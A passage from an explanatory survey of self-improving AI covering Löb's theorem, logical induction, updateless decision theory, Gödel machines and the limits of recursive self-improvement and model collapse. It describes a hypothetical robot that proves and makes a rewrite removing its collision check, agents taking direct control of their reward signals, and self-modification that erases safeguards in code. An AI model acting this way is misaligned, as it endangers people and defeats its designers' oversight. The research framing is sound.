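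A commenter on the oracle post doubted that, in real life, agents could keep leaving the button press to their successors forever. As with proof-based agents, a deadline would prevent this, and valuing later presses less might too. The designers of an endlessly improving agent would therefore have to choose its goals with this problem in mind.

### Betting on mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and refines them over time.

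The algorithm works like a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. The traders are programs whose running time on day n grows no faster than a power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. A *logical inductor* is any series of prices that no such trader can exploit.

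For example, suppose that on day n the market prices the claim that the 2ⁿ-th decimal digit of π is a 7. By day 200, nobody could calculate that digit directly. If about one digit in ten is a 7 and the price stays at 15 cents, a trader that sells one share a day gains 5 cents a day on average. These gains can't continue forever, so unless some fast program can predict the digits, the price must settle near 10 cents.

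The algorithm produces such prices by simulating more and more traders, giving each a budget, and setting the day's prices so that their combined bets can earn almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The property most relevant to successors is *self-trust*. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for φ being above 80%, a logical inductor's present probability for φ is at least about 80%. The reason can be seen with a bet that pays $1 if φ is true, but is cancelled and refunded if the later price of φ is 80 cents or less. If the market keeps selling such bets for 60 cents, a trader can repeatedly buy one, wait, and sell a share in φ if the later price is above 80 cents. Each such sale leaves the trader with a gain of at least 20 cents whether or not φ is true, so the market must eventually stop underpricing these bets.

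The delivery robot lacked something close to this when it considered a faster suggester. With it, the robot could treat a later conclusion as probably correct without proving that the reasoning behind it will be sound. If its axioms are consistent, a logical inductor also comes to give a probability near 1 to the claim that they yield no contradiction within a given proof length, for any computable limit on that length. An agent could therefore treat the hidden contradiction that worried Fallenstein and Soares as very unlikely, but couldn't rule it out.

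The algorithm needs an enormous amount of computation because, to enforce the budgets, it considers every combination of true and false that the traded statements might have. A hundred unrelated statements have about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to list them once.

A faster algorithm wouldn't solve the deeper problem that self-trust holds only in the limit. One could replace the first billion days of prices with random numbers and still have a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a billion days. Demski and colleagues note that the early beliefs can be "almost anything". So an agent deciding on a rewrite today can't infer from the theorem that today's probabilities are any good.

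The market also corrects its errors through repeated bets, but an agent might make a particular rewrite only once. Demski and colleagues expect that an agent can't learn how good permanent self-modifications are, because at any finite time it has seen only some of their consequences.

### Proofs of limited length

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real machine can find only fairly short ones, so one might hope that an agent could safely trust all proofs up to, say, a million characters long.

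An agent can partly justify trust in its own axioms by considering only proofs up to a fixed length. If the axioms yield no contradiction within n characters, the agent can prove that fact, in principle by checking every string of that length. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that much shorter proofs exist, but that their length grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. So the agent can rule out a contradiction among the proofs it might find in its lifetime, if it has the resources to produce the proof that does so.

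A single argument that covers every limit is more dangerous. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers statements p(k) that depend on a number k. Suppose a formal system proves, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the system also proves p(k) for every k beyond some point. Critch expects that in practical proof systems, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

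The required growth is slow because the proof follows the same pattern for every k. Only the numeral for k gets longer, at about log k characters. Even 10¹⁰⁰ has only 333 binary digits. Once the limit leaves room for the whole argument, the restriction on length no longer matters.

Suppose each of an agent's successors suggests an action, and the k-th successor may use proofs of up to k characters. If the agent had a single proof that all these successors were trustworthy, it could also prove that every suggestion after some point was at least as good as the default, whatever the suggestions were. Limited computing power therefore doesn't remove the obstacle for an agent whose successors use ever longer proofs.

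Critch's main example shows that the theorem can also be useful. Two programs can read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument at first. The FairBots cooperate because their code guarantees that a short proof of cooperation leads to cooperation, and the bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists. A successor's code can't guarantee that an action is good just because someone has proved it is.

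### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues approach the problem through *decision theories*, which are rules for choosing actions based on beliefs and goals. They ask which decision theories an agent can use without ever strictly preferring to modify itself.

Some well-known decision theories fail because an agent following them would choose to rewrite itself to act differently. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10, or $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its current situation refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays.

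*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), introduced by Wei Dai in 2009, chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself in a fair world, where results depend only on what the agent does, not on how its code works. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it and scores equally well. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

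UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can cause poor coordination. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2. It may therefore choose red both times, and would do better to rewrite itself.

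The strongest theorem in *Understanding Trust* shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action under five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the response to just one observation and can't force another self-modification.
- Self-modifying has the same value as behaving identically and already having the changed response.
- The agent knows that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though not which action it will choose.
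- Its separate choices don't conflict as they do with the two buttons.
- It expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best combination of choices it can work out now.

The paper compares the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, and making that rigorous would need something like Christiano's uncomputable logic.

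The result has a more basic limitation as a guide to self-improvement, because its agent can find the action with the highest expected utility without using any computation. Such an agent gains nothing from a faster search, whereas real programs modify themselves largely because computation takes time and memory. Demski and colleagues want to extend their theorems to agents with limited computation, starting from logical induction, but its early beliefs are too unreliable to be a good basis for commitments made in advance. They conjecture that extra conditions on those beliefs would be enough, but have not proved it.

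### Trust for a limited time

Zhang and colleagues propose that self-improvement needs only approximate trust in a successor for a fixed number of steps, T. In their construction, a program reads its own source code, simulates it for at most T steps, evaluates the record of the simulation and outputs a modified program, which then runs in its place. Both the evaluation and the modification must always finish. The time limit keeps the evaluation decidable.

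The paper proves that the successor will run the same kind of loop if the change leaves the loop's code intact and any new evaluator and modifier also always finish. This guarantees the successor's structure but not how well it performs. The paper doesn't define how accurate "approximate" trust must be, or show that the errors stay small over many generations. Its optimality theorem covers only the version that works as a Gödel machine, which faces the original obstacle.

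A program that simulates its successor for a fixed number of steps, T, also can't detect one that works well for T steps and erases its evaluator at step T + 1. It can't fully observe a successor like itself either. Simulating T steps takes at least T steps, so if the successor also begins with a simulation of length T, the program's simulation ends before the successor has evaluated or changed anything. The program could fully observe a successor with a shorter horizon, but then the horizon would shrink with every generation, much as the theories weaken when each agent can trust only a theory weaker than its own.

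### What a bounded agent can justify

A bounded agent can run a successor on particular inputs and prove facts about code it understands. The agent may also have good evidence that the successor's future conclusions will usually be right, but none of these results turns that evidence into a guarantee for any particular rewrite.

An agent that rewrites itself endlessly needs more and more confidence in each new rewrite. To keep the total risk below 1%, for instance, it could accept a risk of 0.5% for the first rewrite, 0.25% for the second, and half as much each time after that. By the twentieth, it would have to be sure that the risk was below about one in 100 million.

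Temporary changes are easier to justify. An agent could install a new suggester for a million steps and have a timer restore the old one unless the results were good. It would need to trust the new suggester only to do no irreversible harm during that period, and it could learn from repeated trials. But the timer would have to be in hardware or software that the agent can't modify, because Zhang and colleagues prove that when a program of the kind they study can rewrite all its own code, some series of changes will remove any safeguard in that code.

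## Can a real agent and its world be written down as axioms?

A machine could trust its own reasoning completely and still make a harmful rewrite, because every proof starts from axioms that somebody wrote and that may be wrong. The Gödel machine's axioms describe its hardware, its surroundings and its goal. Its designers can't derive those descriptions from logic, so they have to rely on measurements, manuals and guesses.

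### A valid proof of a harmful rewrite

Suppose a warehouse robot runs as a Gödel machine and earns one point for each parcel it carries along a corridor. Driving takes eight seconds. Before each trip the robot spends two seconds checking its camera for people, and it waits if it sees anyone. A collision loses it 10,000 points. The designers watched the corridor for a week and saw nobody, so they added an environment axiom that the corridor is always empty.

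With a million seconds left, the searcher finds a rewrite that removes the check and takes eight seconds to install. The current program would make 100,000 trips, and the new one would make 124,999. The machine also has to prove that waiting would not be better. Suppose any further proof would take at least another 100 seconds. The current program would make ten trips in that time, and no program could make more than 124,987 in the time left. Waiting would give at most 124,997 trips, two fewer than switching now, so the machine has proved the target theorem and removes the check.

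In fact, someone is in the corridor on one trip in a thousand. The old program would have waited each time and lost little by it. The new one has about 125 collisions and finishes with roughly −1.1 million points instead of 100,000. A single false axiom caused this, even though the proof contains no mistake and the goal penalises collisions heavily.

The result could have been even worse if the machine had seen a person before making the rewrite. The instruction *state2theorem* could have added the sighting to a proof. If the axioms also imply that the camera is reliable, the sighting contradicts the axiom about the empty corridor, and from that contradiction the machine could prove a target theorem for any rewrite.

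### Making the axioms uncertain

Schmidhuber replies that formal proof still makes sense in an uncertain world, because the designers can include axioms for probability and expected reward. Machine-learning researchers often prove theorems about methods for random environments, and a Gödel machine could do the same. He adds that probabilities avoid some consistency problems. If the machine has proved only that the corridor will probably be empty, seeing a person there doesn't contradict what it proved.

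Probabilities could also have prevented the bad rewrite. Removing the check is worthwhile only if people appear on fewer than one trip in 50,000. Suppose the axioms treat every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first, and the machine learns from its camera. By Laplace's rule of succession, after n clear trips the probability of meeting someone on the next one is 1/(n + 2). The machine would therefore need about 50,000 clear trips before it could justify removing the check permanently. If people appear on one trip in a thousand, the machine has practically no chance of seeing that many clear trips in a row.

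But this calculation assumes that the frequency stays the same. If the owner opens the warehouse to visitors next year, 50,000 clear trips this year are poor evidence of safety. The designers could allow for changes in frequency, but they would have to specify what kinds of change are possible and how likely each is. Schmidhuber's reply covers uncertainty only among the possibilities that the designers included.

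A wider class of environments would include more possibilities. In one of the narrower classes that Schmidhuber lists, the current input always identifies the state of the world. That would be false if a shelf hid part of the corridor, because the same camera image could precede a clear trip or a collision. A class containing every world that a program could generate is much less likely to exclude the real one, but it can make expected utility impossible to compute.

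Schmidhuber also considers worlds that no program could generate. Physicists describe nature with real numbers, most of which are uncomputable, yet their axioms and theorems are finite strings of symbols, which a machine can use too. Similarly, he says that people couldn't write scientific papers about assumptions they couldn't formalise. That seems right, but scientists have also formalised many assumptions that turned out to be false.

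### Faults in the hardware

According to Schmidhuber, designers can fully describe any *abstract* model of a computer with axioms. But the machine runs on a physical chip, which may not match the model. For example, computers usually store fractional numbers to about 16 significant digits, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. If the axioms treat addition as exact, the machine can prove that regrouping a long sum to save time never changes the result, even though it can on the chip.

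The designers can correct this by writing down the rounding rules, but they can't write down flaws they don't know about. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium chip gave wrong answers to certain divisions. Axioms copied from the chip's manual would have been false, and an agent's designers would have had no reason to change them before the discovery.

To handle random faults, Schmidhuber proposes a Gödel machine that treats its own hardware as probabilistic. It would derive statements that are true with some probability instead of certain theorems. He thinks this may be the most realistic version, since all physical hardware makes errors. Suppose each step fails independently with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and checking a proof takes 10¹² steps. The chance of an error is then about 0.1%. If the machine runs the check twice, the chance of errors in both runs is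 about one in a million.

A machine can allow for random faults if it knows roughly how often they occur and whether they are independent. Errors from a design flaw like the Pentium's aren't independent, because running the calculation again would repeat the mistake. The machine still needs a true axiom about how its hardware fails, and it has to use that same hardware to reason about the axiom.

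### Writing down the goal

The robot's reward axioms have to refer to an input, such as a signal from a scanner at the end of the corridor, because they can't refer to parcels directly. If the robot found a way to send itself that signal, it could earn more points by doing so than by carrying parcels. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, discusses a 2011 result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that some advanced agents would maximise their reward by taking direct control of their inputs in this way. Schmidhuber's protection against "bogus" utility functions wouldn't prevent this, because the robot would keep its original function, which adds up scanner signals, and fake only the signals.

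Orseau and Ring pose a related dilemma in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). In their "Simpleton Gambit", a scientist you trust completely offers an operation that will make you happy forever but as intelligent as a stone. A Gödel machine whose utility is total reward should accept if it can prove that the operation works. Such a machine closely resembles Schmidhuber's machine that deletes its proof searcher.

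Defining "better" is harder still for a large neural network. A formula can express that a sorting routine should put its inputs in order, but nobody has a comparable formula for a good summary or sound medical advice. The designers could instead use a test score, such as the number of correct answers to 10,000 questions. If the current network gets 8,500 right and a candidate gets 9,000, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality shows that a candidate that was really no better would have less than a 1 in 250,000 chance of such a lead.

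That bound holds only if the questions are a random sample of those the network will face in use, which is another environment axiom. The score may also leave out something important. If the candidate gained its extra points on trivia but made new mistakes about drug doses, most people would consider it worse.

The machine could avoid the problem by accepting only rewrites that produce the same outputs in fewer steps. It would then need no definition of a good answer, but the network would only get faster, and its answers would never improve.

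### An agent that is part of its world

The usual model separates an agent from its environment, which sends it observations and receives its actions. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, object that a real agent's code and memory are physical things, which the environment can change or destroy. An agent that doesn't account for this may take serious risks. For instance, if a robot's axioms allow its memory to change only through its own instructions and inputs, the robot might prove that driving through a flood can't damage its program.

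In their first model, the agent proposes its next program at each step, but the environment determines which program it gets. The two are usually the same, but a technician might install an update or a fault might change a few bits. In the second model, the environment also runs the agent's program, so the agent is a region of the world. Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a square of cells and scores a point for every step in which a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. It may have to dodge moving patterns that would destroy the heart, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may soon disappear.

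Orseau and Ring write that the Gödel machine can't, even in principle, predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. The one exception they allow is a protocol for outsiders to submit a new program with a proof that it is better. Their criticism fits the axioms Schmidhuber gives, in which the world affects the machine's memory through inputs. But in his general set-up, the machine's next state depends on the environment's state as well as its own, so designers could presumably add axioms about outside changes. They would need such axioms for his machine that spends ten years building itself faster hardware. They would also have to describe the computer as a physical object, with a power supply and people who can open the case.

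These assumptions can't all be avoided by finding an agent that does well in every environment. Orseau and Ring show that no such agent exists once the environment can read the agent's code. For any agent, some environment gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Any guarantee of good performance therefore has to exclude some environments. Orseau and Ring say they greatly lack insight into the environment that matters, the universe in which people live.

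### Attempts to build the machine

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, another paper in the 2011 volume, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber reported on their attempt to build a Gödel machine. As far as they knew, nobody had completed one. They found three difficulties in the original specification. Its utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, which is awkward to program. The target theorem doesn't make clear how setting *switchbit* leads to running the rewrite. It is also unclear how the machine should store its lifetime, its rewards and its model of the environment in its own memory.

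They addressed all three with *continuations*. A continuation is a description of what a program will do next, such as "drive to the shelf; if a parcel is there, pick it up, otherwise go back". When the next instruction has only one possible result, their utility function is

u(s, c) = E[r(s)] + u(s′, c′)

Here s is the machine's state and c is its continuation. E[r(s)] is the expected reward in that state, and s′ and c′ are the state and continuation after the next instruction. The new target theorem compares a continuation that waits until a set time and then runs the rewrite with one that carries on as usual.

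The reward rule always comes from the machine as it is now, as in the original design. But the model of the environment comes from the state under evaluation, because the machine should update the model as it learns. This seems to leave a loophole, since a rewrite might replace the model with one of a more rewarding world, and the formula would then calculate expected reward from the new model.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest that the machine could look for a proof by running both continuations on a copy of its state. The copy is a sandbox, so a bad candidate can't damage the real program. Sandboxing would not have helped the warehouse robot, because the simulated corridor would also have been empty.

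They also write that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Before the first rewrite, the searcher mainly uses a fixed share of the computing time, perhaps half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. They warn that a badly chosen utility function could lead the machine towards a poor program. A false environment axiom could do the same, as with the corridor.

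The design needs a language in which a running program can inspect and change itself. One method is to write an interpreter in the language it interprets and run one copy inside another, but this is inefficient. Running the machine directly on a processor would be faster, but the designers would need axioms for the processor's whole instruction set. In 2012 the two authors returned to nested interpreters in *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, a chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*.

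Steunebrink's system, Sleight, uses a single interpreter. He told MIRI that it divides work into very small blocks and can pause a program between any two, which gives it 50 million chances a second to do so. A self-modifying program in Sleight can disable itself, but it can't crash the interpreter.

A machine can inspect its own memory more easily than it can reason about what it finds there. Steunebrink explained that automated reasoning methods usually assume that their data stay fixed while they work. If the data include the reasoner's own memory, each step of reasoning changes them. Sleight normally pauses a process before inspecting it, but a long pause would stop the solver from doing its job. It can also take a snapshot and let the process resume at once, but the snapshot then goes out of date. To use the snapshot in a proof about a future rewrite, the machine has to work out what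 will have changed by then. Schmidhuber notes that it can sometimes do this by analysing the running code, but that some values may be impossible to read or deduce.

Modifying a copy avoids some of this difficulty, because the copy can stay unchanged while the machine studies it. Steunebrink pointed out that this is dangerous in its own way, since a flawed but powerful successor might be impossible to stop. He was also unsure how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover itself.

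No full implementation seems to have followed, and Wikipedia's article on the Gödel machine states that nobody has created one. The name can be misleading. Markose observes in a paper on genomic intelligence that it has become popular to call self-improving code-based systems "Gödel machines", so a system with that name may not require any proofs. By 2022 Steunebrink was working on a different design, Holon, which is meant to work out the properties of a whole from those of its parts, including whether a desired property will survive a change (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022).

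### Steunebrink's three objections

Steunebrink had become openly critical of the proof-based approach by the time he received a safety research grant of about $197,000. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, reproduces the abstract of the project, which makes three objections:

- Proofs depend on idealised assumptions that describe both the real world and the designers' intended constraints inaccurately and incompletely.
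- Because of Löb's theorem, proof-based systems progressively lose trust in their future selves or offspring.
- Finding a significant rewrite that is provably beneficial takes either tremendous foresight or an intractable search.

The second objection is too broad, since Fallenstein found infinite sequences of theories that preserve a limited form of trust. AI systems that find proofs have weakened the third objection, though it hasn't been shown that they can prove target theorems. They help much less with the first, because a better theorem prover doesn't make false axioms true.

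Steunebrink told Kumar that "we cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity", and that designers can't foresee every environment an agent will enter. This is a strong argument against relying on one complete description, but not every useful proof needs one. A proof that a network sorts nine numbers depends only on a small part of the hardware description, not on corridors or visitors. But a target theorem concerns all the reward for the rest of the machine's life, so it usually depends on much more of the world.

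As an alternative, Steunebrink proposed a system that makes small, reversible changes and keeps those that experience supports. This system also assumes that the future will resemble its trials, but it can undo a change when the results are bad. A Gödel machine could adopt the same policy if it proved that the policy was worthwhile. The warehouse robot would have had no reason to adopt it, because the robot's axioms already ruled out the collisions that a trial might have revealed.

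## Can a closed system improve itself without limit?

Steunebrink's alternative to the Gödel machine needs no target theorem, so it avoids the search for proofs and the Löbian obstacle. But it could still run out of improvements, and some researchers argue that this must happen to any system that gets no outside information.

### Recursive and unbounded improvement

Self-improvement is recursive if gains make further gains easier, and unbounded if it has no limit. Yampolskiy combines the two in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, describing a truly recursive system as one that escapes diminishing returns and makes larger improvements over time.

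Recursive and unbounded self-improvement can each occur without the other. An optimising compiler that compiles itself is recursive, because each version produces the next, but it soon stops improving. Lu (2026), in *The Computational Boundary of Inference*, gives an example of unbounded improvement that isn't recursive. A program answers yes-or-no questions by a slow general method and stores the answers in a table. With unlimited memory, it can keep adding to the questions it answers quickly forever, but it never gets better at extending the table.

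A system's reach, performance and speed can also have separate limits. Its *reach* is the set of problems it could solve given as much time and memory as it needs. Its performance is how well it does a task with the resources it has, and its speed is how quickly it works. For example, Yampolskiy points out that a program that has completely solved checkers cannot play any better, but it could still play faster.

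### The limit on reach

Lu's closure theorem shows that self-modification alone never lets a system solve a task that no fixed program with the same resources could solve. Let A be a resource that the system can consult, such as a database. The class C(A) contains every yes-or-no task that some program with access to A can solve for all inputs. If A is empty, these are the computable tasks. If a program with access to A can carry out each of the system's revisions, and the whole process always stops with the right answer to some task D, then D was already in C(A).

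The proof stores everything the system can change, including its solver, its evaluator and the part that designs improvements, as data for a single fixed program. That program reads the data, makes the next change, and repeats until the system gives its answer. It consults only A and gives the same answers as the self-improving system. The theorem holds for any number of revisions, and it also applies to a Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher.

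No series of self-modifications can therefore end in a program that decides, for every program, whether it will stop. A system could come close, in one sense, by first answering "never stops" for every program, then running them all and correcting its answer whenever one stops. No correction would be a mistake, and every answer would eventually be right. But the system could not determine which of its remaining "never stops" answers were final, so it would never have solved the problem.

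The theorem puts no limit on speed or practical skill. A program that checks every string of symbols, in order of length, will eventually find every theorem that follows from its axioms. No self-modification can add to those theorems while the axioms stay the same. But such a search is impractically slow even for proofs of 1,000 bits. A system that improved until it could find such proofs in an hour would prove the same theorems but be far more useful. Lu therefore says that the theorem doesn't show that future gains will be small, or that AI systems can't automate useful research.

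Yampolskiy gives a simpler argument that does seem to rule out such gains. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, modifies itself, and then solves it. The modification was part of how the original program reached the solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy concludes that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as its successor.

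This is true only if "capable" refers to what a system can eventually do. Suppose a chess program loses to beginners today but will beat grandmasters after playing against itself for a month. By Yampolskiy's reasoning, it can already beat grandmasters, but it would have to train for a month before making its first move.

### Training on one's own output

A separate argument concerns what a system can learn from generated data. Generative models produce text or images that resemble their training data, and this output can be used to train their successors. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that training indiscriminately on such output makes the rarest parts of the original data disappear. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues had described training loops in which quality or diversity declines unless each generation gets enough fresh real data, a decline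 researchers call *model collapse*.

Suppose one word in a hundred in the original text is "heron", and each new model learns word frequencies from 100 words written by the previous one. The first such sample has a 37% chance of not containing "heron". If it doesn't, the next model gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model will use it.

The same thing happens to a bell curve. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) explains that if each model fits a bell curve to samples from the previous model's curve, the spread shrinks until only a single point remains. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that this takes roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation, so with a million samples per generation, the curve would last about a million generations.

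Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, turns model collapse into a general argument against recursive self-improvement. In generation t, a share α_t of the training data comes from the real world and the rest from the current model:

P′_t = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

Here P is the distribution of real data, Q_t is the distribution the current model produces, and P′_t is the mixture that the next model learns from. If α_t, the share of real data in that mixture, stays constant above zero and the model can represent any distribution perfectly, Q_t converges to P. But Zenil argues that a truly autonomous system must rely more and more on its own output, so α_t approaches zero and the system inevitably decays. With no real data, it loses diversity because each finite sample misses some rare cases. As the real share vanishes, the model's average also drifts from the true average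 because too little real data remains to correct its errors. Zenil concludes that a system needs a continuing supply of outside data.

As a small example of this drift, suppose each model in a series estimates the average height of a population and is given the correct standard deviation, 10 cm. The first model is trained on the heights of 1,000 real people, so its typical error is about 0.3 cm. If each later model is trained only on 1,000 heights that the previous model generated, the errors accumulate, and the hundredth model's typical error is about 3 cm.

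But the error can stay bounded even as the real share approaches zero. If each successor trains on at least 1,000 heights, 100 of them from newly measured people, and the number of generated heights keeps increasing, the typical error never exceeds about 0.7 cm. The extra generated heights reduce each generation's sampling error, so 100 real heights are still enough to correct it. In this example, the error depends on the number of people measured for each generation and hardly at all on their share of the data.

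The models can avoid unlimited drift even without new measurements, if they keep the old ones. Suppose each model trains on the original 1,000 heights and all the heights earlier models generated. Each new batch then has less effect on the overall average than the one before, and the typical error never exceeds about 0.4 cm. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that real models can also avoid collapse if generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. According to later analyses described in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), severe collapse depends on strong assumptions, and collapse may be milder in realistic training.

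So Zenil's conclusion holds for a system that discards its real data and gets no more, but showing that the share of real data shrinks toward zero isn't enough to establish it. A system can still avoid decay without improving. In the last version of the example, no later model can be expected to estimate the average height better than the first one did.

### Can computation create information?

The *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, explains why the later models can't do better. Let M be an unknown fact about the world, X the data that someone has collected about it, and Y anything computed from X alone. Then

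I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

where I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If M is the true average height and X is the 1,000 measurements, Y could be a million generated heights. They might look like far better evidence, but they can't narrow down the true average any further than the original measurements did.

Lu proves a related result that doesn't need probabilities. If two situations give a system the same observations but require different answers, no rule can give the right answer in both. For instance, if a person has privately chosen one of two goals for the system and left no evidence of the choice, the system can't work out which goal it was by thinking harder, but it could learn this from a single truthful message.

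Zenil goes further and claims that intelligence can't grow at all in a closed loop because the loop generates no new knowledge. The usual counterexample is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given the rules of chess but no human games, and became better than any person by playing against itself. Yet the rules already determine the best moves in every position, so AlphaZero gained no information in the classical sense.

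Finzi, Qiu and colleagues support this objection in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). They accept the inequality but point out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could immediately work out perfect chess play from the rules, but for any real observer, the rules are very different from a trained player. Finzi and colleagues therefore define *epiplexity*, which is roughly the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and which computation can increase.

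Finzi and colleagues tested whether computation can produce material worth learning from. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. One rule produced a simple pattern, which the models learned quickly and then had nothing more to learn. Another produced results that looked random, and the models made no progress. With a third, the models kept improving and extracted a lot of structure. The three rules are almost equally simple and took the same amount of computation to run, so computation can produce material worth learning from, but it doesn't always. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure, doesn't guarantee that the structure will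 help with any particular task.

Their distinction also answers one of Yampolskiy's arguments, because a limit on the length of a program's description does not limit its skill. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Mahoney that the shortest description of the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than log n. One can reconstruct the nth version by running the first one and counting to n, so a million generations add only about 20 bits. Yampolskiy infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. But the same reasoning applies to AlphaZero, whose trained player could be described by the rules, the learning program, the starting point for its random numbers and the number of training steps. That description would be short, but turning it into a chess player would take thousands of hours on specialised processors.

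### What a closed system needs

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) imagines a circle of philosophers who talk undisturbed for thousands of years. They might develop a great deal of mathematics, but they would never find out how many moons Jupiter has.

In Schaul's definition, a closed system has no inputs or outputs. An observer outside it measures how well an agent inside performs, but can't send the results back in. The agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function. Schaul argues that it can master any desired capability if three conditions hold:

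- The feedback contains enough information to learn from and continues to match what the observer wants.
- The agent's experience stays broad enough to cover everything the observer cares about.
- The agent has enough memory and computing power.

"Any desired capability" is too strong, since a closed system can't perform uncomputable tasks or learn about Jupiter's moons. Schaul thinks limited computing power may be a temporary obstacle, because computing power may keep growing. The feedback and coverage conditions are harder to meet, because more computing power doesn't automatically satisfy them. Even perfect feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, since an agent may never try the behaviour that would earn the best score.

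Schaul's example is a closed system for mathematics, containing an agent, a proof checker such as Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a store of intermediate results. The agent earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. Over time it might learn to break hard problems into reusable steps and eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, at which point the observer would stop the system.

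The proof checker makes the feedback reliable, but if the collection is finite, the rewards eventually run out. If the designers instead rewarded every new theorem, the agent could earn points forever by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on. To keep making progress that the observer values, the system also needs a way to judge which problems are worth solving. If that judgement is poor, a closed system has no independent standard for correcting it. Schaul makes the general point that an agent can use feedback to correct its behaviour, but not to correct the feedback itself.

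Schaul proposes giving the agent many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. A separate critic would only have to judge whether each game was worth playing, which is easier than scoring every sentence the agent produces. But the critic would still be inside the system, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet found a method that works. Human preferences come from outside the system, and an agent can learn to exploit a model trained to imitate them.

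Zenil makes a similar exception to the argument for decay where a formal environment that a computer can run, such as a game, fully determines the right answers. Zenil expects learned judges to decay along with the models they judge, and models to exploit fixed but imperfect tests. The survey by Chen and colleagues similarly found that self-training in working systems succeeds in mathematics and programming, where a system can check its answers, and gets worse where it can't.

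### Physical limits and growing complexity

Yampolskiy notes that the speed of light, quantum noise and the supply of matter all limit computation, and that no future hardware can remove these limits. Computing speed therefore has a ceiling, which rules out Chalmers's speed explosion, though Yampolskiy adds that today's computers are far from the limits set by the matter available in the universe.

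He also compares creating intelligence to building a perpetual motion machine, which would violate the conservation of energy. The comparison is weak because a program that trains itself without outside information still takes in energy, through the electricity that runs its computer.

Other items on Yampolskiy's list concern complexity. One, which he calls the Munchausen obstacle, is that a system complex enough to improve itself recursively may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. Even a system that understands itself at first may lose that ability as it improves, because its complexity could grow faster than its intelligence. He adds that a complete model of the system would fill its entire memory and leave no room for the results.

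These are good reasons to doubt that a system could predict everything its successor will do. But a system can make many improvements without a complete model of itself. A programmer can speed up a sorting routine without understanding the rest of the operating system, and AlphaZero improved without any theory of how its network worked.

Accumulated errors may be a more serious problem. Yampolskiy warns that faults too small to affect performance are hard to detect, so each generation may pass them on and add more. Eventually they could make the system break down or misjudge its successors. A closed system can only check for these faults with its own tests, which may contain some of the same errors.

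### Systems that are not closed

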